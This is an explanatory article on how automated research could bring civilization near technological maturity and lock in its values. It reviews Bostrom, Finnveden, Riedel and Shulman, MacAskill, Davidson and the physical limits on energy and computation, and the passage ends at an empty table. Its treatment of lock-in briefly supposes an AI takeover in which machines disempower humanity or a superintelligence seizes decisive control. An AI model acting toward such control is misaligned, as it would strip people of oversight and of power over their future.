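# Rapid approach to technological maturity as a reason the coming decades are decisive

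## What the argument claims

Technological maturity is a hypothetical condition in which a civilization has nearly all the capabilities that physical law and practical feasibility allow. Several philosophers and forecasters think artificial intelligence could bring humanity close to it within years or decades by automating research. They also think the values and institutions in force at that point could shape everything afterwards, which would make the decades before it unusually important. The idea is part of the literature on longtermism, the moral view that the very long-run future matters greatly because most lives and most value may lie there.

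The argument starts from the observation that new technologies have repeatedly disrupted the societies that adopted them. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman hosted by the research organisation Forethought, gives the examples of farming, which brought large groups of people to live close together and so favoured hierarchy over older egalitarian values, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism to spread. A ruler or creed that has mastered one set of technologies can lose power when the next set arrives. If there is a limit to what can be invented, this source of change must eventually end. That would ordinarily seem too remote to worry about, but it might happen while people now living still held power if machines did the inventing and made centuries' worth of progress in a few decades. No later invention could then bring down the order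 in place at that time.

Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Technology has a ceiling. Physical law and the available matter and energy limit what any civilization can do.
2. Automated research could bring civilization near that ceiling within decades.
3. Near the ceiling, inventions stop arriving to unsettle societies, and a major source of social upheaval disappears.
4. Whoever holds power then can make the arrangements of the time last, perhaps for millions of years.
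5. Which arrangements those are depends on what people do beforehand.

A reader can reject one step of the argument and still accept the others, but the effect on the argument depends on which step is rejected. Someone who thinks discovery is endless has no reason to expect the upheavals to stop. If a reader agrees that technology has a limit but expects reaching it to take two thousand years, they can accept everything else and still deny that the present decades are special, since people living nearer the time would be better placed to act.

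The argument also claims that the outcome is still open. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that civilization could stabilize many of its features for millions or trillions of years, in many different forms, so that early events decide which form lasts. They compare this view with four others. In three of them the outcome is already largely settled: humanity almost certainly goes extinct within a million years, Darwinian pressure turns intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, or moral reflection reliably leads it to one particular goal. In the fourth, the future never becomes predictable. They think the fourth is unlikely, but allow that someone could reasonably argue for any of the other three. They argue mainly that people could build very stable institutions, and say much less about whether people would.

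### Technological maturity

The usual definition of technological maturity comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines it as attaining capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature society could still make small discoveries, and the feasible maximum excludes feats that physics permits but that nobody could ever work out how to perform. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the same paper when they define maturity more briefly as the point by which a society has invented all major technologies.

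The difference between these definitions affects when a society would count as technologically mature. Suppose engineers have a complete, tested design and a single prototype of a machine that can mine ore, smelt it and assemble a copy of itself. Such machines might later run the factories of a whole planet and, much later, after a long expansion into space, put every reachable star system to use. A society could meet the shorter gloss with the tested design alone. Bostrom's wording includes productivity, so a society would also need the factories. Neither definition requires it to have used all the resources within its reach. Hanson (2008), a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson that reaches a million years ahead, describes such a civilization, whose technology ran into hard limits long ago but whose colonists are still spreading outward from Earth into fresh matter and energy.

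Faster research produces designs sooner, but it does less to speed up the building of factories, and the settlement of distant stars can go no faster than light. The predicted calm would begin some time between the discovery of the designs and the completion of the factories. Knowledge alone would not end the upheavals, because a design archived for years can still unsettle a society when someone first produces it in quantity. The upheavals would end, if they do, once the technologies that bear on power (weapons, surveillance, automated labour) are both known and in wide use. Full maturity may not be necessary for that. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that change would slow well before full maturity, as the space of possible innovations becomes more fully explored.

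### The completion conjecture

A ceiling on technological capability might exist without civilization ever coming near it. Bostrom expects civilization to reach it because of a thesis that *The Future of Humanity* (2009) calls the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture holds that if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", civilization will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Technology here includes techniques, processes and institutions as well as machines, so double-entry bookkeeping counts along with the tractor.

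The conjecture rests on the idea that the choice of research path affects when a capability arrives but not whether it does. If funders neglect a line of work, general progress in instruments and understanding continues. Eventually, either the neglected technology becomes so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough, or researchers reach the same capability by another route.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would fail to achieve it. Or a technology might be well within reach but never get built, even though research continues. Restricting the conjecture to important basic capabilities helps with the second problem, because a useless device that nobody bothers to build is then not a counterexample. The EA Forum's short reference entry, *Technological completion conjecture*,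 drops this restriction and covers all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, which makes its claim stronger and easier to refute.

The conjecture applies only if research continues. Extinction or a lasting collapse would end research, and deliberate choice could too. Bostrom's shorter chapter from the same year, also titled *The Future of Humanity*, considers a world with a single highest authority. In the past, a country that stopped its own growth risked invasion or forced reform by countries that had kept growing. A world government would have no such competitors, so it could permanently halt technology far short of maturity. The conjecture's condition would then fail, but a single early decision would still have fixed the course of history, so a civilization can settle its future without reaching maturity.

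The conjecture also includes no date. It is equally compatible with a wait of thirty years or a million, so the argument's urgency comes entirely from the separate claim about automated research. The conjecture covers only what a civilization will be able to do. Bostrom stresses that having a capability does not determine whether or how anyone will use it. That depends on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and cultures in place when they do, the choices of individuals and institutions, and luck. If the conjecture is right, people today have little influence over which capabilities a civilization ends up with, and any long-run influence they do have must come from affecting these other factors.

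The economist Bryan Caplan doubted that the stock of useful discoveries is finite. Hanson had often told him that people would discover all useful science and technology within a million years, and Caplan, writing for Econlib (2010), asked whether one could say the same of art. Perhaps there are only so many truths, but "useful" may be closer to "interesting" than to "true", in which case people could keep devising new applications forever. This is a fair objection to the idea that the list of discoveries could be completed, but it does less to weaken the argument about upheaval. Even if new combinations never run out, each may resemble thousands of earlier ones so closely that it adds little value and shifts little power. The upheavals would continue only if inventions on the scale of the printing press never ran out, and an endless supply of novelties does not guarantee that.

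### Lock-in

The argument predicts a durable outcome called lock-in, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define most carefully. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if, before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability. For example, if many independent groups sent waves of settlers into space in different directions, and coordination among them then became permanently impossible, a single government for all of Earth's descendants would no longer be a possible future.

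Forethought's essay bases the test's probabilities on what an imaginary observer would expect after watching millions of civilizations like this one. This observer still treats some things, such as the weather, as random. Not knowing how the future will go therefore does not make it open, because it might already be settled in a way that nobody alive can see.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in differently, as a state in which key aspects of a civilization's future are almost impossible to change. That definition misses cases where people are able to make a change but never want to. If a dynasty of immortal rulers could revise its constitution but is certain never to do so, the constitution is as permanent as if revision were impossible. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill treats such cases as central and therefore prefers the uncertainty test. One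 drawback, which the test's inventors admit, is that it gives the same result for a society that rashly and permanently adopted its first guess about how to live and for one that reflected for a thousand years, remains willing to listen, and is unlikely to hear anything new.

Under this definition, a locked-in world can keep changing. MacAskill's example is a contest between the United States and China for dominance after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Either country's system of government might change greatly over later centuries, but which country wins could still make a lasting difference to how well things go. MacAskill's term for what matters is persistent path-dependence. An effect has this property if it could easily have gone otherwise, lasts for a meaningful share of civilization's whole future, and predictably changes the expected value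 of that future. Lock-in is a high degree of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp threshold.

### How the idea developed

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the broader claim its best-known phrase, and MacAskill (2020) collects the relevant passages in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* In 1984 Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote "We live during the hinge of history", giving the pace of scientific discovery as the reason and a spread through the galaxy as what humanity could gain. In a 2015 talk in Oxford, he added that humans may be the only intelligent beings in the observable universe, so a failure here might be a loss for all of it. MacAskill observes that Parfit's written work asserts the claim without arguing for it. The 2015 talk contains one argument, which doesn't involve a ceiling on technology: a species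 on many planets is safer, because a single disaster can destroy a species confined to one.

The idea of a ceiling on growth draws on Hanson (2009), who argued in *Limits to growth* that present rates of economic growth cannot continue for another ten thousand years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* reproduces the calculation, in which compound growth soon outruns the number of atoms in the galaxy. A limit that distant gives no reason to single out the next few decades. Bostrom's 2009 writings connected the ceiling more closely to the present. The shorter chapter imagines a sphere of technology expanding from Earth at a large fraction of the speed of light, and suggests that the kinds of lives inside it would depend partly on initial conditions. "It is conceivable, therefore," Bostrom concludes, that choices made this century "could have extensive consequences". Later writers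 have stated the claim less cautiously.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described a quicker route, in which the first superintelligent system might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and its goals would then determine what happens to all accessible resources. MacAskill called these ideas the Value Lock-In view to distinguish them from the Time of Perils view, on which the present matters because extinction risk is unusually high and will later fall. The argument from maturity is related to the Value Lock-In view but does not require a single all-powerful machine, because new technology would also stop arriving in a world of many rival powers.

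Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, combined these ideas in a 2021 series of essays called "Most Important Century". He argued that AI that automates science and technology would probably arrive this century, that progress would then explode, and that the resulting societies might be stable for billions of years. A column in Common Dreams (2021) traced the idea back to Parfit and noted that Karnofsky had narrowed the period from the next few centuries to this one. The narrower period rests almost entirely on expectations about AI.

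In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the two weakest parts of the series, but argues that this century would still be important without it, in a more modest way. It would be the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very unlike them, even if billions of years of unpredictable change followed. Karnofsky also suggests that people might have to secure an open future. If the alternatives include futures fixed by governments or relentless competition, establishing an open one could itself be the most important event of the century.

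MacAskill's position has changed over the same period. In the 2020 chapter, he judged it quite unlikely that the present is the most influential time ever, defining influence by how much good a given amount of resources can do. By 2025 he was writing about a race through many major technologies in years or decades, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* and, with Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The two positions are compatible, since a century can have lasting effects without being the most influential of all. *Persistent Path-Dependence* explicitly links technological maturity to permanence, arguing that once a society has discovered essentially everything it could discover, new technology brings no more upheavals.

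### Why extinction need not be likely

The argument concerns the direction that a surviving civilization takes. Extinction also counts as lock-in, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list it as an example. But the argument would still apply if extinction were impossible, because a civilization can last a billion years under good institutions or terrible ones. Lock-in doesn't have to be a disaster, since a society might want to make basic human rights permanent.

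Many longtermists have resisted this focus on direction. They hold that the effects of present actions, other than those on extinction, wash out over long periods, so people today should prevent extinction and leave the rest to posterity. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill replies that extinction is less exceptional than it looks. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization on Earth. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos at roughly even. If both chances are one half, the probability that another civilization would replace ours is three in four. Preventing human extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and anyone who still gives it full value must believe that humans would do better than their replacements. That belief is a judgment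 about the quality of distant civilizations, which the washing-out view was supposed to rule out.

An AI takeover raises the same difficulty. Machines that disempowered humanity would probably build a growing civilization, so anyone who calls that outcome bad for the long term is comparing two kinds of future in which civilization survives. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow this comparison but forbid one between, for instance, American and Chinese dominance. This reply removes a reason to dismiss in advance the possibility that human choices have effects lasting a billion years, but it doesn't prove that any do. That remains a question for evidence about technology and institutions. MacAskill estimates that the range of possible values for the future will narrow by about a third this century, and that most of the narrowing will come from things other than extinction or disempowerment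 by AI.

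## How far today's technology is from its physical limits

### Why present growth must end

The argument from maturity depends on technology having a ceiling, and the simplest reason to believe it has one is compound growth. MacAskill puts the world economy's current growth at about 3.5% a year. If growth slowed to 2% and held steady for 10,000 years, which is less time than people have been farming, output would grow by a factor of 1.02 to the power 10,000, or roughly 10⁸⁶. MacAskill calculates that each atom in the galaxy would then have to account for about 10¹⁹ times the world's present output.

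The calculation comes from Hanson, who used a faster rate, with the economy doubling every fifteen years, or growing about 4.7% a year. Ten thousand years then contain 667 doublings, a growth factor of about 10²⁰⁰. With 10⁷⁰ atoms in the galaxy and some ten billion people alive today, each atom would have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people at the present standard of living. Magnus Vinding points out in *The future of growth* (2017) that after only three thousand years at this rate, each atom would already have to support one person at today's standard. By then nobody could have reached more than a small part of the galaxy, which is 100,000 light years across.

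MacAskill's answer implies about 10⁶⁷ atoms, a thousandth of Hanson's number, but the disagreement makes almost no difference to when growth would end. At 2% a year an economy grows a thousandfold in 350 years, so a thousandfold error in the ceiling moves the end of growth by 350 years out of 10,000.

Caplan objected that prosperity might not depend on atoms at all. In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), he imagines a universe with only one person and a very good virtual reality machine in which that person is a god. Hanson doubted that virtual experiences, however enjoyable, could supply living standards as high as the calculation requires. The physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), argues instead that a fixed supply of necessities eventually limits the whole economy. If supplies of physical resources stopped growing while the economy kept growing tenfold each century,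 food, energy and materials that began as half of the economy would make up 5% of it after one century and 0.5% after two, and would eventually cost next to nothing. But people cannot do without them, so a single rich buyer could purchase the entire supply and raise the price.

That reasoning works for an economy measured in money, but it doesn't settle how much happiness a given quantity of matter can yield, which is closer to Caplan's question. This omission matters little for the argument from maturity, since a virtual paradise gives its owner no new weapons or factories to use in overthrowing a government.

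Growth could also stop far short of the physical limits. The world economy's annual growth rate fell from about 6% in the mid-1960s to about 3% in recent years, and Vinding takes seriously the possibility that the fastest growth in history is already over.

### Energy

Murphy had earlier calculated how long energy use could keep growing in Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011). American energy use has grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. Murphy lowered this to 2.3% for convenience, which gives tenfold growth per century, and started from a world total of 12 terawatts. Solar panels of 20% efficiency covering all land would supply about 7,000 terawatts, and demand would reach that level in 275 years. Perfect panels across land and sea would meet demand for about 400 years, and a shell of perfect panels around the Sun would meet it for 1,350 years. After about 2,450 years, civilization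 would need the output of all hundred billion stars in the galaxy. Murphy's 2022 article starts from 18 terawatts and gives similar times, with demand reaching all the sunlight that hits Earth in just over 400 years and the Sun's whole output in 1,300.

A new energy source such as nuclear fusion would not postpone the 400-year limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Murphy calculates that if energy use kept growing at 2.3% a year, the planet's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Only moving industry off the planet would help. Murphy does not expect energy use to keep growing at that rate. World population will probably stop growing, fossil fuels made most of the past growth possible, and growth in energy use has already slowed over the last fifty years.

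These limits have more to do with how much industry there is than with how much people know. Limits on how well an individual machine can perform better indicate how much remains to be invented, and physicists have studied those limits most closely for computers.

### Computation

Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any physical system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the more energy the system has, the shorter that time is. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this formula to a one-kilogram computer. If its whole mass were available as energy, according to E = mc², it could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Laptops of the time performed about 10¹⁰, which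 left a gap of roughly a factor of 10⁴⁰. If computing power kept doubling every two years, as in the general form of Moore's law, the gap would close in about 250 years. Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long.

No engineer is likely to build this machine. Lloyd assumes complete control over every particle in a plasma at about a billion degrees, and correcting the computer's errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd also considers a less extreme design made of ordinary matter, which stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and could reach about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. That is more than ten orders of magnitude slower than the plasma, but Moore's law would reach this limit only about seventy years sooner.

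In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the physicists Krauss and Starkman calculated the most computing any civilization could ever do. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies will pass permanently out of reach. They imagine self-copying machines that spread outward at almost the speed of light, turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam the energy home, collecting about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules in total. The accelerating expansion also fills space with extremely faint radiation. Keeping a computer colder than that radiation takes a constant supply of energy, which sets the minimum energy needed to process each bit. Dividing the total energy by this minimum gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the entire future.

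That number is only about 400 doublings away from a single bit. At one doubling every eighteen months, computing would reach it in 600 years, the limit Krauss and Starkman give for Moore's law. Vinding reports a later estimate by Krauss of under 400 years, partly because computing power has already been doubling for more than a century. The calculation assumes that the force behind the acceleration stays constant. If it strengthens over time, the limit is much lower.

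### Landauer's limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer found a limit on erasing information that is a more useful standard for judging real chips than a billion-degree plasma. At the smallest scale, physical processes never destroy information. When a computer resets a memory cell to zero without keeping a copy of what it held, that information goes into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. Erasing one bit therefore takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

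Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), used this to estimate how much more efficient AI chips could become:

1. One joule of energy pays for at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.
2. The basic operation in an AI chip combines two numbers into one. If each number is eight bits long, sixteen bits go in and eight come out, so the chip loses eight. Intermediate steps lose a few more, and Davidson rounds the total to ten.
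3. One joule therefore pays for at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.
4. Chips available in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule.
5. The ratio is about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The second step is the least certain. A chip that works with four-bit numbers erases about half as much per operation, and an inefficient circuit erases more. But even a tenfold error there would change the answer by only one order of magnitude. Whether engineers can get anywhere near the limit is a larger uncertainty. Davidson cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that current chipmaking methods leave room for about a 200-fold improvement, a little over two orders of magnitude. The remaining four orders of magnitude would have to come from a different kind of device.

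### The room for better AI

AI can also improve through better software and more chips. Davidson adds up all three sources of improvement in units of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

The estimate for software starts from the human brain. Davidson assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and projected that training GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take about 10²⁹, assuming the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If one operation is worth as much in the machine as in the brain, the machine needs 100,000 times more computation to learn, so better software could save at least five orders of magnitude. Software could also improve on the brain, because people spend little of their lives in concentrated study, the material they learn from could be much better, and evolution found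 the brain's methods by blind search. Davidson and a colleague, Houlden, thought these improvements could add another four to ten orders of magnitude, for a total of nine to fifteen. Davidson uses the midpoint of twelve.

The figure of twelve orders of magnitude is the weakest in the estimate. The first five come from a comparison with a model that did not yet exist. If such a model can do far more than any one person, the comparison overstates how wasteful its training is. The other seven came largely from interviews. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson said the method was to ask various people how learning could improve beyond the level of the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, and then have others review the results. He called these estimates "especially speculative".

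Davidson estimates the limit on chip production from the supply of energy. Data centres used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20% of that, so AI used roughly 0.1 to 0.3% of the total. That share could grow a hundredfold, to 10 to 30%. Solar power on Earth could multiply the energy that the economy captures by about 3,000. Together these increases would allow 300,000 times as much power for AI, or about five orders of magnitude more. Panels in space that caught all the Sun's light would add another factor of a billion, bringing the total to fourteen orders of magnitude. In Murphy's figures, energy use would grow tenfold per century for 1,350 years, or by 13.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson's equivalent, without the hundredfold rise in AI's share, is about 12.5, which is close for numbers this rough.

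Better software alone could therefore raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. Adding the 6 from better chips brings the total to 18. Building more chips brings it to 23 with energy captured on Earth, or 32 with the Sun's entire output. Davidson published these estimates in a rough research note and expressed limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. He also set aside regulation and diminishing returns, either of which could slow progress long before physical limits did.

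These totals measure the inputs to an AI system, and it is hard to infer from them what the system could do. A trillionfold increase in effective compute would not make an AI a trillion times better at chemistry, and nobody knows how far beyond the best human chemist it would take one. If AI has a lot of room to improve, that both strengthens and weakens the argument from maturity. AI could become a much stronger researcher, which would shorten the wait for any given invention. But AI technology itself would also have a long way to go, and because it affects political power at least as much as the printing press did, the upheavals would not be over while it was still improving at that scale.

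### Technologies near their limits and far from them

Many familiar machines are already close to their maximum possible efficiency. Murphy points out that electric motors are 80 to 90% efficient, so no future motor can beat them by more than about a quarter. White LED lamps give ten times as much light per watt as filament bulbs and are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Lighting efficiency has risen tenfold per century over the long run, as candles gave way to gas lamps, then filament bulbs, then LEDs. At that pace, it will reach the physical limit before 2100.

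The best gas-fired power stations already turn more than half of their fuel's energy into work, so their efficiency cannot double. Solar panels have somewhat more room to improve. Good commercial ones turn a little over 20% of the sunlight that hits them into electricity, so even a perfect panel would produce less than five times as much.

Other technologies are further from their limits. The most heat a heat pump can deliver per unit of electricity is the indoor temperature in kelvin divided by the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. For a house at 20°C on a 10°C day, that is 293 divided by 10, or about 29 units, but real heat pumps deliver around four. Only about 1% of the energy mines use to crush rock goes into breaking it. A typical field of crops stores roughly a thousandth of the year's sunlight as food. The gap for AI chips, a factor of three million, is larger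 than any of these.

Averaging such figures into a single distance to maturity would be misleading, because an efficiency measures how well a machine does a fixed job, and inventors often change the job. An electric car's motor may waste only a tenth of its electricity, but most of the rest goes into moving a tonne or two of metal to carry one person, so a lighter vehicle would save far more than a perfect motor could. LEDs may be close to the limit for lighting a room, but a display worn in front of the eye needs only a tiny fraction of that light to show the same scene. Radio signals have always travelled at the greatest speed physics allows, yet the amount of information they carry has kept rising for more than a century.

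Many capabilities also can't be measured by efficiency. Nobody can put a percentage on how close medicine is to preventing ageing, or on the share of all possible weapons that people have already thought of. Yet discoveries of this sort are the most likely to upset a political order. The history of motors and lamps is evidence that physical limits are real and that some industries reach them, but it is weak evidence about biology or surveillance, where nobody has calculated a limit.

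Machines near their physical limits can hold back an economy even when other things are improving fast. A factory needs motors, furnaces and power lines as well as designs, so if the equipment can't get much better, even free designs lower the cost of its products only so far. The world now uses about 1% less energy per dollar of output each year. Murphy argues that this cannot continue for long, because the remaining efficiency gains in most applications are well under a factor of ten. Once those gains are used up, more output would mostly require more machines and energy.

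### How a ceiling could move

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, and a computer can in principle avoid them. In 1973, as Lloyd recounts, the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a machine could carry out any computation using only reversible steps, whose inputs can always be recovered from their results. Such a computer draws energy from a store like a battery, uses it to perform an operation and then returns it. Engineers have built circuits on this principle that give off considerably less heat than ordinary ones. In practice the reduction is limited, because every real machine makes errors and clearing them means erasing bits. Davidson's 6.5 orders of magnitude is therefore a ceiling for conventional chips, and he acknowledges that reversible ones could exceed it.

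The limit also falls with temperature. A computer at 3 degrees above absolute zero could erase about a hundred times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. Refrigeration would use up the energy saved on Earth, but not in deep space, where the surroundings are already that cold.

A more remote possibility is that our understanding of physics will change. Past predictions of limits to growth have often failed, and Vinding asks whether these might fail too. The earlier predictions relied on estimates of food and mineral supplies, and people found ways round the shortages. It would be much harder to get round the limits here, which rest on the speed of light, quantum mechanics and thermodynamics. Still, some physicists think it may be possible to create new universes, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has speculated about travel faster than light. If either gave access to unlimited matter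 and energy, the calculations about atoms and stars would no longer hold. Vinding considers such possibilities unlikely and adds that the true limits could equally be many orders of magnitude lower than physicists now believe.

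## How automated research could speed up discovery

At the pace of recent decades, people would take centuries to approach most of these limits, if they got there at all. Technological maturity can arrive within decades only if research becomes many times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the most detailed case that it will. It argues that once AI can do the work of human researchers, the world will probably make as much technological progress in ten years as it would in a hundred at recent rates.

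### Two growth rates

The amount of human research in the world grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year. They measure this effort as the number of human researchers needed to match all the research-relevant thinking that AI systems do. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold, and these two trends multiply. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) for GPT-3.5 in late 2022. Less than three years later, a better model cost about four cents per million.

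The figure of 25 is based on the assumption that companies use these gains to run more copies of equally able systems, but they could run smarter ones instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not estimate how much that would add, but they expect it to be a lot, since the best human researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues.

They describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. The ratio is smaller if we compare how often each doubles. AI effort would double about 4.6 times a year, while human effort doubles about once every 18 years, so AI effort would double about 80 times as often.

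The forecast starts at parity, the point at which AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers do, because fast growth matters little while AI's contribution is small. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity likely within two decades and possible within a few years. A shortage of chips is unlikely to prevent it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. Models produce about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher one working day, so OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with about ten million human researchers worldwide. But AI systems still cannot do a researcher's whole job. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and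 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, a shortage of electricity has already stopped training runs from growing. In the aggressive one, training runs can still grow, and a software feedback loop begins in which AI improves AI software and the better AI then makes further improvements without more hardware.

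| Growth per year after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training AI | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of AI software | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort, total over ten years | 10⁷-fold | 10¹⁴-fold |

The conservative scenario is less cautious than its name suggests, because it assumes that software efficiency keeps improving 2.5-fold a year for ten years even though training runs have stopped growing. In the past, efficiency and training runs grew together, and Chan and colleagues point out that some software advances help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one of them. Without bigger training runs, efficiency might improve much more slowly.

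MacAskill and Moorhouse also generously assume that a gain in training efficiency produces an equal gain in the number of copies. According to one of their notes, cutting the compute needed to run a model by a factor of X takes roughly X² times as much effective training compute. A 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency would then cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of only about 1.6, and the conservative scenario would yield a hundred-thousand-fold rise over the decade instead of a ten-million-fold one. However, their estimate also leaves out the benefit of smarter models, which makes it lower.

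### The 2025 growth rates against newer data

These inputs date from early 2025. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, gives newer figures. Each year, computing power per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together these make effective compute grow about elevenfold a year, which the report rounds down to ten.

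Tenfold growth a year is well below 25-fold, but the gap comes from how the two figures were estimated, not from a slowdown. Genewein and colleagues chose a cautious figure for improvement in algorithms, and they cite other estimates of up to sixfold a year. They also report that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen between five- and thirteenfold a year since 2023, which fits the tenfold fall that MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. But prices are an imperfect measure of software progress, because better hardware and competition between sellers also lower them. Multiplying the fall in prices by the growth in computing power therefore counts some of the hardware improvement twice. If AI research effort grew tenfold a year instead of 25-fold, it would still rise by a factor of 10¹⁰ over a decade, a thousand times the total in the conservative scenario.

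Demand has grown faster than the 2025 estimate assumed. MacAskill and Moorhouse checked their figure for computing power against the revenue of AI companies, which they thought was growing two- to threefold a year. Todd (2026) finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold during 2026. Computing power may not have grown as fast, because companies can earn more from the same chips by charging more.

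The models' capabilities are also improving faster. The best score on an index that combines many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the length of tasks AI can complete to double every seven months, but Chan and colleagues interpret data from the evaluation group METR as showing that it has doubled about every three months since 2024.

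### The idea production function

More research effort brings more progress, but not in proportion. Economists describe the relationship with an idea production function, an equation linking the pace of technological progress to research effort and to what people have already discovered. Its usual form is:

dA/dt = d × Sᵃ × Aᵇ

A is the level of technology, S is research effort, and dA/dt is the rate at which technology improves. The d on the right is a constant that sets the scale. The exponents a and b stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

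If b were 1, a fixed number of researchers could raise the level of technology by the same percentage every year. With b below 1, the percentage shrinks as technology advances, probably because researchers find the easy ideas first. Economists compare this to fishing out a pond. If b is negative, even the absolute gain from a year's work shrinks.

The exponent a describes how the pace of progress depends on the number of researchers working at the same time. If a is 1, a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results, so a is below 1. If a is 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about thirty times as fast.

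The main evidence on b comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper estimates how many researchers it has taken to keep the economy's technology improving. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, it found that the effective number of researchers has risen about 20-fold since 1930 while the rate of progress has stayed roughly constant, so each researcher now adds about a twentieth as much to growth as a researcher did then.

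That decline could come from ideas becoming harder to find or from crowding among researchers. The historical data do not cleanly separate the two, because the number of researchers and the level of technology rose together. If a is 1, meaning that crowding does no harm, the data imply that b is about −2.1. If a is 0.75, crowding explains part of the decline and b is about −1.4. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that about half of the apparent crowding effect arose because the most talented people went into research first, so average ability fell as the profession grew. Copies of an AI system would not become less able as their number grew, which is a reason to expect a to be closer to 1 for AI.

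### Fitting a century into ten years

The equation makes it possible to work out how much research effort a century in a decade would take:

1. Rearranging the equation shows that moving from one level of technology to a higher one takes a fixed total of Sᵃ, added up over time. If a is 1, this is the total number of researcher-years, and it makes no difference when people do the work.
2. Take one year of work by today's researchers as the unit. Over a century of 4% growth, yearly effort rises about 55-fold, and the total comes to about 1,340 units.
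3. Ten years of faster research must supply the same 1,340 units. If effort grows at a steady rate, it must end the decade roughly 900 times higher than it began.
4. If a is 0.5, each year's effort counts only as its square root. The century's total falls to about 320 units, but crowding makes it much harder to fit that total into ten years. Effort must then rise roughly 27,000-fold.

The exponent b does not appear in these steps because ideas get harder to find by the same amount in the ordinary century and in the compressed decade. The comparison depends only on a and on the 4% growth rate.

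The same method gives the number of years of ordinary progress that would result from the ten-million-fold rise in the conservative scenario.

| Value of a | Rise in effort for a century in a decade | Progress from a ten-million-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
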